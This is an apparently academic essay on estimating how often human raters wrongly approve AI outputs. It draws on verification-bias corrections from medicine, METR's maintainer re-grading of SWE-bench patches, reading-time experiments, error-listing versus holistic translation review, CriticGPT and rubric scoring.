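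If the raters recorded their confidence in every verdict, researchers can correct most of the selection bias by estimating the number of errors at each confidence level and adding up the estimates. This works only if experts graded some outputs at every level. Researchers cannot make this adjustment if nobody recorded the reason for the selection.

The distortion can be large. Alonzo re-analyses a study of 487 people who came to an emergency department with chest pain. Everyone had a heart scan, but doctors did the definitive examination on only 50 of the 80 people with a positive scan and 28 of the 407 with a negative one. Of those 28, 15 had heart disease. Without correction, the scan seems to catch 74% of cases, and the Begg and Greenes correction lowers this to 24%.

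If the corrected figure is right, more than half of people with a negative scan had heart disease. That is possible in an emergency department, but it seems more likely that doctors picked those 28 because something else about them was worrying. If so, 24% is too low, and the 28 examinations don't show by how much.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) compares several corrections for another heart scan. Only 471 of the 2,688 patients had the definitive examination (30% of those with a positive scan and 3% of those with a negative one). Without correction, the scan appears to catch 97.5% of cases. The Begg and Greenes correction gives 82%, and a method that allows selection to depend on the disease itself gives 71%. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on why doctors referred some patients for the examination and not others.

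A panel that re-grades text can avoid this argument more easily than a hospital can, because reading a rejected answer takes only some of an expert's time. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, suggest examining a random sample of people who test negative, but point out that this exposes people who show no sign of disease to unnecessary procedures, discomfort and possible complications.

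### When the sample contains few errors

Even a properly random sample can give a very unstable estimate if experts find only a few errors in it. Cronin and Vickers describe a screening study of 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. After correcting for the patients who had no biopsy, they estimate that the scan catches 57% of cancers.

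The estimate would have been 63% if the biopsies had found four cancers among those 40 patients, 69% with three, 77% with two, 87% with one and 100% with none. Each cancer in the sample represents ten in the whole group, so a single patient can change the estimate by ten points or more. Chance could easily produce two cancers in one sample of 40 and five in the next.

The number of errors that experts find matters more than the size of the study. Cronin and Vickers discuss a heart scan study of 14,273 patients that found 32 cases of disease among the people with negative scans who had the definitive examination. If it had found 25 or 40, the corrected estimate of the share of cases the scans caught would have moved only from 65% to 68% or 62%. By contrast, a study of 435 people produced a corrected estimate that a cervical cancer test caught 100% of cases. It had found no missed cases, and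 finding one would have lowered the estimate to 70%.

Standard confidence intervals don't reliably reveal this. When Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which one in ten had the definitive examination, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 77% of the time. One common method calculates an interval by drawing repeated samples from the data and measuring how much the answer varies. If the data contain no missed cases, the samples won't either, and the answer will look certain.

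This becomes a bigger problem for expert panels as models improve, because most of the outputs that raters reject are then right. Suppose a model gets 950 answers right and 50 wrong, and cautious raters approve 700 answers, including 20 of the wrong ones. The false approval rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If experts grade a random 30 of the 300 rejected answers, they should find about three errors. Finding one would give an estimate of 67%, and finding five would give 29%. The panel would have to grade a much larger share of the rejected answers, or start with more outputs, before it could say anything useful about the raters.

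### METR's study of code that passed its tests

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which experts re-graded computer code that an automated grader had already judged. The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source software projects. An AI model writes a patch, a proposed change to the project's code, and the grader runs tests to decide whether the patch solves the problem.

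METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the 12 projects in the set. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models and said whether they would accept each one or ask for changes. They could turn down a patch because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was badly written. A "wrong" patch in this study is therefore one that a maintainer would not accept, and some of these work.

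The researchers also tested how strict the maintainers were by mixing in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers knew that some patches were written by people but not which ones. They accepted only 68% of these 47 patches, but on average rated them about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches.

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore scores 50%. The grader's pass rates needed no adjustment because all the human patches passed the tests. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the grader's pass rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. Without the human patches, readers might have attributed about 11 points of the gap to the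 tests rather than to the maintainers' strictness.

The 68% is based on 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, and a model with a 34% acceptance rate could have an adjusted score between 42% and 62%. METR's reported error bars leave out this uncertainty. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones, whereas reference standards usually contain both kinds of error.

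METR's main analysis uses an approved-only design. Maintainers reviewed only the patches that had passed the tests, and METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that had failed, which sets r to 1 in the formula. METR also reports results for passing patches alone and calls this the false positive rate, but the share of passing patches that maintainers reject is the wrong share among approved, not the false approval rate.

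The published figures allow a rough estimate of both. The five models attempted 95 problems each, and 265 of the roughly 475 patches passed, or 56%. The gap before adjustment was 34.9 points, so maintainers must have accepted about 21% of all the patches and rejected another 35% that had passed. About 63% of the approved patches were therefore wrong by the maintainers' standard. If every patch that failed the tests was wrong too, the tests' false approval rate was 35/(35 + 44), or about 44%.

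The assumption about failed patches seems reasonable, and METR tested it. The maintainers looked at 31 failed patches covering 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those problems. Correcting for that raises the false approval rate from 44% to about 45%. Because the sample is small, the true share of valid patches among the failures could be as high as 19%. The false approval rate would then be about 49%, and the unadjusted gap would shrink by about eight points but remain large.

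Those calculations treat the 31 patches as a random sample, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not choose them at random. The patches came from a pilot and a later check. If they happened to come from problems with unusually good tests, the true share of wrongly rejected patches could be higher than 19%. Reviewing 31 failed patches drawn at random would have taken the maintainers no longer, and the Begg and Greenes correction could then have replaced the assumption with an estimate.

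## Does unlimited time turn a rating into a reference standard?

The Begg and Greenes correction assumes the panel's verdicts are correct, so it is only as good as those verdicts. Because specialists are expensive, researchers sometimes use extended review by ordinary people as the reference standard instead.

Extended review will probably catch first-round raters' mistakes if those mistakes came from checks the raters skipped. The stories in QuALITY average about 5,200 tokens, or about 3,900 words, which take 16 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Wen's freelancers had three minutes, enough to read only about a fifth of a typical story at that speed. An unhurried reviewer can read the whole story, open the sources an answer cites, and run a program on awkward inputs.

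Extra time alone helps little with some errors. A reviewer who doesn't know that two drugs interact badly can repeatedly read an answer that recommends both without noticing anything to look up. A false argument can also persuade a careful reader.

To measure how much extra time helps, researchers would have to randomly assign reviewers of the same outputs to different time limits, then score every reviewer against answers that none of them had helped to set. Published studies usually do only part of this.

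### Forty-five seconds against the whole text

QuALITY comes close, because two groups of workers answered the same questions under different conditions. In the timed version, workers could read the question and its four options for as long as they liked before pressing a button to reveal the story. They then had 40 seconds to skim it or search for keywords. After the story disappeared, they had five seconds to choose an answer, and a blank counted as wrong. Five people did this for each question. The untimed workers, who supplied the gold label, read the whole story.

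The timed workers were right 48.2% of the time (guessing would give 25%), while individual untimed workers matched the gold label 91.2% of the time. Both groups came from the same pool of 45 people, who had passed a reading test that 103 others failed, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain much of the gap. The timed workers were also trying, since they got 83.8% right on planted questions that a quick search could answer.

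This 43-point gap still isn't a clean estimate of how much extra time helps. Pang and colleagues scored each untimed worker against a label that the worker's own vote had helped to decide. They also dropped the 883 questions on which a full reading had failed to produce a clear answer, which makes extended review look more reliable than it was.

The question writers also had a reason to widen the gap between timed and untimed workers. They earned an extra $1.20 for each question that most timed workers got wrong, as long as most untimed workers agreed with the writer's answer and found the question clear. On average, 4.2 of the ten questions they wrote per story earned the bonus. Because the questions were written to be hard to answer by skimming, they can't show how much skimming hurts accuracy on ordinary questions, where the gap is probably smaller.

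Untimed workers also went through more quality control. If a worker disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of a story's questions, the researchers had another worker redo the story. They discarded a whole round of work from anyone whose accuracy fell below 75%, and excluded 11 workers during the project. The 91.2% reflects both unlimited time and fairly strict supervision, so a panel that copied only the unlimited time might do worse.

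Timed accuracy also rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, even though the time limit stayed the same and the writers were being paid to make the questions harder. The researchers think workers found better ways to search. The improvement is nearly half the gap between timed and untimed workers, so a measured effect of time depends a good deal on how experienced the timed raters are.

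The untimed workers spent 50 to 60 minutes per story, which is under three minutes for each of its 20 questions and about what Wen's freelancers had. But the untimed workers read each story once and used that reading to answer all 20 questions. Researchers who want extended review at a reasonable price could likewise give each reviewer all the outputs that concern one document.

### When a longer limit changes little

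QuALITY compares a quick skim with a full reading. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) compared time limits that were closer together and found almost no difference.

Fourteen paid writers read QuALITY stories and argued for either a right or a wrong answer, with short quotations as evidence. Judges who hadn't read the story then chose between the two answers. All of them had 90 seconds with the story. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments. Judges did best with the quotations alone, so adding the arguments didn't help them.

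The researchers varied the limit in a pilot with a smaller group of judges. Everyone had 60 seconds in the first round. After some judges complained that they couldn't finish reading the arguments, the researchers set a 90-second limit for half of the questions in the second round, and in the third they gave judges 90 seconds for half and 120 for the rest. They concluded that limits between 60 and 120 seconds made "virtually no difference", and that judges were, if anything, slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90.

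No round included both the 60-second and the 120-second limit, so comparing the two also reflects anything else that changed between rounds. The judges had more practice by the third round, and practice added about four points in the main study. The writers had also seen which of their arguments worked, and they earned 50 cents each time a judge chose their wrong answer, compared with 10 cents for a right one. More persuasive writing could have hidden a small benefit from the extra minute. Comparisons within a round avoid this problem, and those differences were small too.

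A longer limit can help only people who would use it. In the main study, half the judges who saw the arguments answered within 57 of the 90 seconds available, and judges who spent longer on average were no more accurate. Two minutes is also far too short to read a whole story, so judges with 120 seconds were still skimming, and Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may not have been long enough. Their result is compatible with QuALITY's, because accuracy may barely change as the limit rises from one minute to two, then improve a lot once people can read everything.

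One table in the paper gives judges' accuracy in rows labeled "time-limited only" and "untimed only", but every judge in it had 90 seconds. The labels describe how the researchers chose the wrong answer for each question. In the "time-limited only" row, it was the option that had fooled QuALITY's timed workers. In the "untimed only" row, it was the option that QuALITY's untimed workers had rated the most tempting. Judges who saw just the story scored 70.2% in the first row and 62.5% in the second, but this difference is not evidence that people did worse without a time limit.

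Pay may also explain why people don't use extra time. Parrish's judges earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if they were right. The researchers estimated that a judge who took 90 seconds per question and was right 65% of the time would make $16.40 an hour. Without a time limit, a judge who spent 16 minutes reading the story and then answered correctly would earn 55 cents, or about $2 an hour. Pang and colleagues avoided this by paying untimed workers $6.50 per story plus bonuses, or about $16 an hour, close to what their timed workers earned. Reviewers who are paid per item will probably still hurry, even if they are told to take as long as they like.

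### Pathologists with and without a clock

In one comparison from medicine, the judges are experts. *Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms for detection of lymph node metastases* (Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues, 2017) reports on CAMELYON16, a competition to build software that finds breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The test set had 129 microscope slides, 49 with cancer and 80 without.

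Eleven pathologists rated each slide on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely tumor. They worked in a flexible two-hour session meant to resemble routine work, which allowed about 56 seconds per slide. A twelfth pathologist judged the same slides with no time limit.

The researchers scored the pathologists by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen slide with cancer gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen slide without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The hurried pathologists averaged 0.810, and the unhurried one scored 0.966 (95% confidence interval 0.927 to 0.998). The hurried pathologists therefore put such a pair of slides in the wrong order about one time in five, and the unhurried one about one time in thirty.

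Only one pathologist worked without a time limit, so the study can't separate the effect of time from that pathologist's skill. Skill clearly varies, since the eleven pathologists with a time limit scored from 0.738 to 0.884, a range almost as wide as the gap between their average and the untimed score. But the best of the eleven still scored below the lower end of the untimed pathologist's interval, so skill alone seems an unlikely explanation for the gap.

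Even with no time limit, the pathologist was not accurate enough to set the reference standard. The researchers also counted how many separate deposits of cancer each judge found, and this pathologist found 72.4% of them (64.3% to 80.4%). If the researchers had used those verdicts as the reference standard, more than a quarter of the deposits would have been labeled healthy tissue, and software that found them would have been scored as giving false alarms. For the training slides, the researchers confirmed the diagnoses with a chemical stain, which shows cancer cells that are hard to see on an ordinary slide however long someone looks.

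How good the software seemed also depended on which pathologists it was compared with. The best program scored 0.994, far above the hurried pathologists. The top five programs averaged 0.960, about level with the unhurried pathologist. A study with only the hurried group could have reported that several programs outperformed doctors.

### What recent studies of AI outputs add

Experiments that give people different amounts of time to grade the same language model outputs seem to be very rare, even among work from 2025 and 2026. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) is more typical. It varied whether answers came with an explanation, and participants judged 17 AI answers to mathematics problems in a session planned to last 45 to 50 minutes. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) varied the length of the outputs in which people looked for errors. Longer outputs take longer to read, so the design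 couldn't separate the effect of length from that of reading time, and the paper recommends that later studies limit or log reading time.

The closest study is *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), which compared people with and without sufficient time. Those with enough time were better at evaluating relevance, trustworthiness and stance. But participants were doing a critical thinking task, some with help from a language model, rather than grading a model's answers. Among those with enough time, people who could use the model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, against 44.3% for people with no access to it. The paper advises caution about these modest differences.

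*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) examined how well people recognise AI-generated disinformation. Judgments of whether the content was true were correct 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds, and 67.3% of the time when they were faster. But people chose their own pace, so the slower judgments may have come from more careful participants, or from easier items where a second look helped. The paper describes the result as exploratory.

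Extra time also seems to do little to help people catch a persuasive mistake. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people were slowest when the model's explanations were extremely persuasive, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Explanations of any kind made people more likely to follow the AI, largely when it was wrong. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports a similar pattern without persuasive writing. People with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer more often to incorrect AI advice.

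*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 participants moved towards an AI's suggestion when assessing pathology images, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. The average was 0.54 under time pressure and 0.48 without it. Without the pressure, people were somewhat more independent but still moved about halfway towards the suggestion.

Over days or weeks, people can find mistakes that they would miss in an hour of reading, because they have time to act on the output. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed eight people who rated a model's answers. They later re-rated 71 of 182 conversations, and when they changed their ratings for trust, accuracy and clarity, they mostly lowered them. Some had run the code or cooked the recipe in the meantime, and others had checked the answer with other people or websites. The study can't show how often first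 ratings are too generous, because it had only eight participants and they chose which answers to revisit.

### What an extended-review protocol should record

Readers can't judge a reference standard described only as "reviewers had unlimited time", because the reviewers may have spent only 30 seconds on each output. Researchers should log the time each reviewer spends on each output. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) did this for seven people who each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Reading a pair in 108 seconds requires about 500 words a minute, which looks like skimming. But one of the quick annotators was a professional reader who kept a steady pace. When the researchers left out each annotator in turn, removing this person changed the overall result about as much as removing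 some of the much slower ones. Time logs can help identify reviewers who may have rushed, and leaving each reviewer out in turn shows how much that person affects the conclusion.

The protocol should also list which tools reviewers used and how. The rater in Wen's study who trusted a faulty program because it passed four self-written tests would presumably have approved it again after a whole day with the same tests. Saved test cases would let someone else see that the review had covered only easy inputs. Researchers also need to know whether a reviewer consulted a language model, since the reference label would then partly reflect the model's output.

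A record of the sources that reviewers opened shows whether they checked the facts or only had the opportunity to. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who checked facts with AI assistance took longer than those without it, and assistance that included evidence slowed them down more than some other forms. The researchers suggest that raters were "perhaps" visiting the linked websites more often. A list of the pages they opened would have shown whether they were.

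Finally, the protocol should specify whether reviewers could decline to answer. Parrish's judges had to pick one of two answers, and a blank counted as a mistake. Pang's untimed workers also had to pick an answer, but they reported separately whether the question had a single best one, so both their best guess and their doubts were recorded.

Forced verdicts can hide a lot of uncertainty. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, raters approved 120 of the 300 wrong ones, or 40%. Suppose that extended reviewers correctly label 940 outputs but can't settle the other 60, of which raters approved 48. Among the outputs that reviewers are sure about, 260 are wrong and raters approved 90 of them, or 35%. Counting the unsettled outputs, the rate could be as low as 33% (90/272), if the only wrong ones are the 12 that raters rejected, or as high as 45% (138/308), if the only wrong ones are the 48 that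 raters approved. Researchers who let reviewers decline can report that range. If they require a verdict on every output, they get a single figure within it that depends on how the reviewers guessed.

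## Should experts list flaws or judge the output as a whole?

A panel that gives experts unlimited time must still decide how they should grade. It might ask them to find every error in an answer, mark where it is and say how serious it is, or it might ask only whether the answer is good enough. The same doctor could reasonably fail an answer when listing its errors and pass it when judging it as a whole.

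In flaw-seeking review, experts list the errors they find. Because a longer list looks like more careful work, they check details they would otherwise skip. They find more real errors this way, but they also list trivial ones and sometimes errors that aren't there. In holistic review, experts judge the output as a whole, so a misplaced comma counts for little. But they don't have to check every sentence, so they can miss errors in smooth, confident prose.

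Both listing flaws and judging the output as a whole can distort the measured false approval rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 300 were wrong and raters approved 120 of them, or 40%. Suppose experts who look for flaws catch all 300 but also fail 100 good outputs over trivial or imaginary faults. Raters approve 90% of good outputs, so they had approved 90 of those 100, and the rate becomes 210/400, or 53%. If experts who judge holistically instead overlook half of the 120 wrong outputs that raters approved, the rate becomes 60/240, or 25%, even though the raters' decisions are the same.

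### Translators who scored and translators who listed errors

The cleanest comparison of the two instructions comes from machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues re-graded translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition. They used 1,418 English-to-German segments and 2,000 Chinese-to-English segments, each one or more sentences long, and chose ten sets of translations for each language pair, some by machines and some by people.

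WMT already had official ratings, which for German came from about 100 researchers and translators, with fewer than one usable rating per two segments. Freitag and colleagues added three more sets of judgements:

- Crowd workers gave each segment one overall score from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). There were 276 of them for German and 70 for English.
- Six professional translators per language pair used the same scale, with three ratings per segment.
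- Six other professionals per language pair listed errors, also with three ratings per segment.

The error-listing method is a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from European research projects. Translators read each segment in the context of its document, highlighted up to five errors and gave each one a category and a severity. Major errors may confuse or mislead the reader, while minor ones are noticeable but don't change the meaning. The researchers counted 5 points for each major error, 1 for each minor error (0.1 if it was a punctuation slip) and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. A segment's score is the average of its three translators' totals, and 0 is perfect.

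The low weight for punctuation matters because punctuation errors made up 20% of all errors in the German translations, and almost none of them were serious. For major errors, the researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. That weight suits a competition, but it doesn't measure how much a major error harms a reader.

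This table shows six of the ten German translations.

| Translation | Official rank | Crowd workers' overall score | Professionals' overall score | Professionals' error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human P | 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| OPPO (machine) | 2 | 5.03 | 3.79 | 2.25 |
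| Online-A (machine) | 8 | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

Linguists produced Human P by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. It came last in the official ranking and fifth with the crowd workers, but both groups of professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check against the original.

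### Expertise or instruction?

The official ratings and the error lists came from different raters following different instructions, so comparing only those two can't show whether listing errors caused Human P's better result. The overall scores from professionals make it possible to separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the instructions.

The crowd workers and these professionals used the same scale, so the difference between their ratings comes mostly from who they were, though the professionals also gave three ratings per segment instead of one. The professionals' average scores for the ten translations spanned 1.84 points, four times the crowd workers' range of 0.46.

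When other professionals listed errors, the ranking of the translations barely changed. Two machine systems swapped places in German, and the Chinese–English ranking was the same apart from one tie. Freitag and colleagues say the gap between human and machine translation is even more visible in the error lists, but the two scales have different units. One way to compare them is to divide the gap between the weakest human translation and the best machine translation by the gap between the best and worst entries. For German, the result is 20% with overall scores and 27% with error lists. For Chinese–English, it is 58% with both. By this rough measure, listing errors widened the gap between human and machine translation a little for German and not at all for Chinese–English.

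Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also found that expertise had a large effect when the instruction stayed the same. Microsoft researchers had claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked the same translations from best to worst. On texts originally written in Chinese, the professionals put the human translation well ahead of Microsoft's (scores of 2.25 and 1.20). The language-technology researchers put it only slightly ahead (1.32 and 0.94), a difference that was not statistically significant. Two professionals is a very small panel, but the result is consistent with Freitag's.

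So if researchers only want to rank systems, they should probably pay for expertise before error lists. A re-grading panel, however, needs the right label for each output. On individual segments, the scores from Freitag's two groups of professionals had a Kendall's tau correlation of only about 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Those differences average out over 1,418 segments, but not in a reference label for a single answer. Some of the disagreement must come from differences between the translators themselves, but none of them used both methods, so we can't tell from the study how much comes from the instruction.

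### Longer lists and more false alarms

OpenAI ran the best-known study of reviewing a language model's outputs for flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that point out problems in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so that the errors were known in advance.

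Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task, and could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both still caught many more of the inserted bugs. The researchers put this down mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. The first two reasons are grounds for caution about using generalists with plenty of time as a reference standard.

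The models caught more bugs than the contractors did, but their critiques also contained far more nitpicks and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, as one would expect if some of the extra claims were guesses. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques covered the serious problems about as well as CriticGPT alone, with fewer nitpicks and inventions than the model but more than people working alone. The researchers could make the model's critiques longer or shorter, but they didn't know which balance between real bugs and spurious claims would be best for training.

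One CriticGPT experiment came close to an approved-only re-grade. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, people re-examined the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second raters re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

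The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had criticised, so the improvement may be smaller than fourfold. If CriticGPT had criticised a quarter of the "flawless" answers, the downgrades would amount to 6% of all "flawless" answers. People who read a confident critique may also have lowered their ratings over problems that didn't exist. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed a reference label that the critique could not influence.

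They had such labels in a smaller experiment with programming competition problems, where tests had already shown which of two solutions was correct. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose and could not run the code, and critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the critics couldn't spot the bugs in solutions this hard. So a longer list of flaws helps a panel only if it makes the verdicts more accurate.

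### Model-assisted review since CriticGPT

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but longer lists of flaws still bring more false alarms. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) tests several AI code reviewers against a set of known issues. Two set-ups that commented freely found 23–29% of the issues, but only 7–8% of their comments matched one. More selective set-ups found 12–20% of the issues, and 25–38% of their comments matched one. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across 20 computer architecture papers. The AI reviews recovered most of the human reviewers' comments, especially the severe ones, but also raised many non-issues.

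Some of these apparent false alarms are probably real flaws that nobody had listed, as most of those checked in *Eval-Pair Matrix* were. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists judge individual points from reviews of papers in *Nature* journals. Some AI reviews identified problems in the papers' code, and one scientist commented, "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out".

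An AI review can also present a flaw as a strength. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that developers write for coding assistants. One file referred to a directory that didn't exist. A human reviewer objected to the reference, but an AI reviewer listed the folder structure as one of the file's good points. An expert who reads such a review first may be less likely to check the directory than one who grades without help.

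How much an AI assistant helps raters also depends on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, an AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of sentences, against 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. The best combination of the two reached 91.3% by accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and giving the other sentences to people, who saw the search results and quotations the AI had found but not its conclusion. Raters who saw its verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much. As raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and showing them the AI's verdict made them worse. A panel of experienced experts may therefore benefit less from an AI assistant than these newcomers did.

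Two other papers suggest narrower uses for models. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) finds that AI code reviewers dwell on style and neglect correctness, and describes a tool that ranks problems by severity and shows only the top few. Freitag's limit of five errors per segment has a similar effect on people. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) concludes that models may be useful for generating comments that people then check, but are not suitable for scoring.

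### Turning a list of flaws into a verdict

Calculating a false approval rate requires labeling each output right or wrong, so someone must decide how many flaws, and what kind, make an output wrong. One option is a severity threshold, where any major error makes the output wrong. Another is to add up the flaws using weights, as Freitag does, and set a cutoff for the total.

Suppose an expert lists the errors in two answers about a medicine. Answer A is well written but gives the wrong maximum dose, which is a major error. Answer B gives sound advice but has seven minor errors, such as clumsy phrases and an outdated brand name. With Freitag's weights, A gets 5 penalty points and B gets 7.

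| Answer | Errors | Any major error makes it wrong | More than 6 points makes it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 major | Wrong | Right |
| B | 7 minor | Right | Wrong |

The choice of rule flips both labels. A rater who approved A and rejected B made two mistakes under the severity threshold and none under the weighted sum. The weights matter too. The MQM standard recommends 10 points for a major error, which would give A 10 points and make it wrong under both rules.

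Weighted sums also penalise length. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, point out that a translation with two major errors loses 10 points, and that repeating the text would double the penalty. Researchers could divide by the number of words, but then a dangerous error in a long answer might hardly affect its score. For a panel that wants to know whether raters approve harmful or false outputs, the severity threshold is the better choice, because an answer can't fail on minor errors alone.

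But the threshold depends heavily on what experts regard as a major error. Kocmi and colleagues compared two groups of professionals who had listed errors in the same German translations. One group recorded 0.53 errors per segment and the other 3.37, and in both groups about a third of the errors were major. The first group therefore averaged roughly one major error per six segments and the second more than one per segment, so with a threshold of one major error, the second group would fail far more of the translations. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups, though the software and the order of the texts also differed. The two groups still ranked 95% of the pairs of translation systems in the same order, so rankings alone would not reveal the difference.

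Professional human translations also fail a strict threshold. In Freitag's Chinese–English data, the best human translation got 2.71 penalty points per segment from major errors, or about one major error for every two segments. A panel can measure its own strictness by including some outputs already known to be good, as METR did with its maintainers. Experts can also discuss their severity ratings. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), at least two specialists listed the errors in each translated passage from the ancient physician Galen, then met to settle every difference over type and severity. That is slow. Having one specialist correct another's list would be quicker, but the first list could bias the second specialist's judgment.

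### Listing flaws and then giving a verdict

Kocmi and colleagues propose combining the two instructions. Reviewers mark each error as minor or major, without categories, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with the marked errors still in view. This took a median of 29 seconds per paragraph, against 38 for full MQM. In two trials, the overall scores matched a separate set of expert error lists better than scores calculated from the same reviewers' marks. The difference was small in one trial.

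An overall score can reflect errors that reviewers don't mark. As an attention check, the researchers replaced parts of some translations with random words. Reviewers marked only 56% of these passages as errors, yet 86% of the time they gave the damaged version a lower score than the original. Some current studies use both methods. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), professional translators marked errors in literary translations and then gave an overall score.

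Recording both the list and the verdict also makes it easier to see where a judgement went wrong. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the AI named a specific problem with how the code worked but passed the change anyway, and in 106 it raised no concern. The verdicts alone would not distinguish these two failures. A reviewer who didn't see a bug needs a better way of searching, but one who saw it and thought it didn't matter may need clearer rules about what counts as wrong.

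Panels could also ask experts to demonstrate each flaw. In the same study, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a change included an input and the output it produced, or a command and its result. Demonstrations should discourage invented bugs, but they don't prove that the behaviour is a fault. Most of the study's false alarms were about behaviour that the official fix also had.

### Rubrics

Much expert grading in 2025 and 2026 uses a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer to a particular question should meet. The grader checks each criterion separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, gives the main reason for moving from single scores to rubrics. A single score doesn't show why an answer received it or what is wrong with the answer. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes a common scoring method, used for the medical benchmark HealthBench, that divides the total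 points for the criteria an answer meets by the total positive points available. Criteria for harmful content can carry negative points. An answer that earns 8 of 10 positive points but also meets a criterion worth −4 scores 40%.

A rubric is a flaw list that experts write before they see the answer. It makes graders less likely to forget a listed point or invent a new one, but an error that nobody foresaw may not lower the answer's score. This is a serious weakness for a panel looking for persuasive mistakes, since a model can meet every criterion and add a false claim that none of them covers.

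Rubrics don't remove the need for judgement either. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts decided separately whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each criterion. Their agreement was 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Much of the disagreement seems to come from partly met criteria. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement between people and model judges was about 20 percentage points higher when they answered yes or no than when they could give partial credit. Some of that gain is automatic, because two options leave fewer ways to disagree than three. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that model judges were stricter than experts about whether an answer met a criterion, and suggests that the two groups treat partial fulfilment differently.

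A total score can also favour the qualities that are easiest to write down as criteria. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean marked six student essays and 24 essays by language models on a 100-point rubric. The models' essays scored 18 points higher on average, mainly because of formal features and organisation. The students' essays did as well or better on creativity and natural phrasing, but the markers agreed less about those qualities. The rubric made the models look like better writers, and a reader couldn't tell why from the totals alone.

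Splitting a judgement into criteria doesn't reliably bring graders closer together either. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared models that scored each criterion separately with people who judged the whole, and also tried the reverse. On one of three datasets, agreement was clearly lower when the models did the splitting (Kendall's tau of at most 0.40, against at least 0.54). On the other two, the difference was under 0.01. The paper attributes the lower agreement to the way the separate scores were combined, so experts who write the list in advance still have the problem of turning it into a verdict.

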